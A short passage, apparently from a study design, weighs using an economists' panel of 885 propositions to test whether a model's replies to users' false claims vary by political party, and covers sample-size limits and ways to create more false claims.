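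Using the economists' propositions looks like the quickest way to get a first estimate. A tester could code them by party, present the false ones as a user's own claims, score the wording of the replies and add the party code to the regression. The main obstacle is a shortage of false claims, since the economists agreed or strongly agreed in 46.4% of their responses and disagreed or strongly disagreed in only 14.7%. The 885 propositions may therefore include far fewer than the 250 false claims per side needed to detect a gap of 0.05 under the earlier assumptions.

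A tester could create more false claims by reversing propositions that economists accept, but could use only the reversed claims that people on one side actually make. The panel also covers only economics, so claims about elections, vaccines and crime would need new panels.
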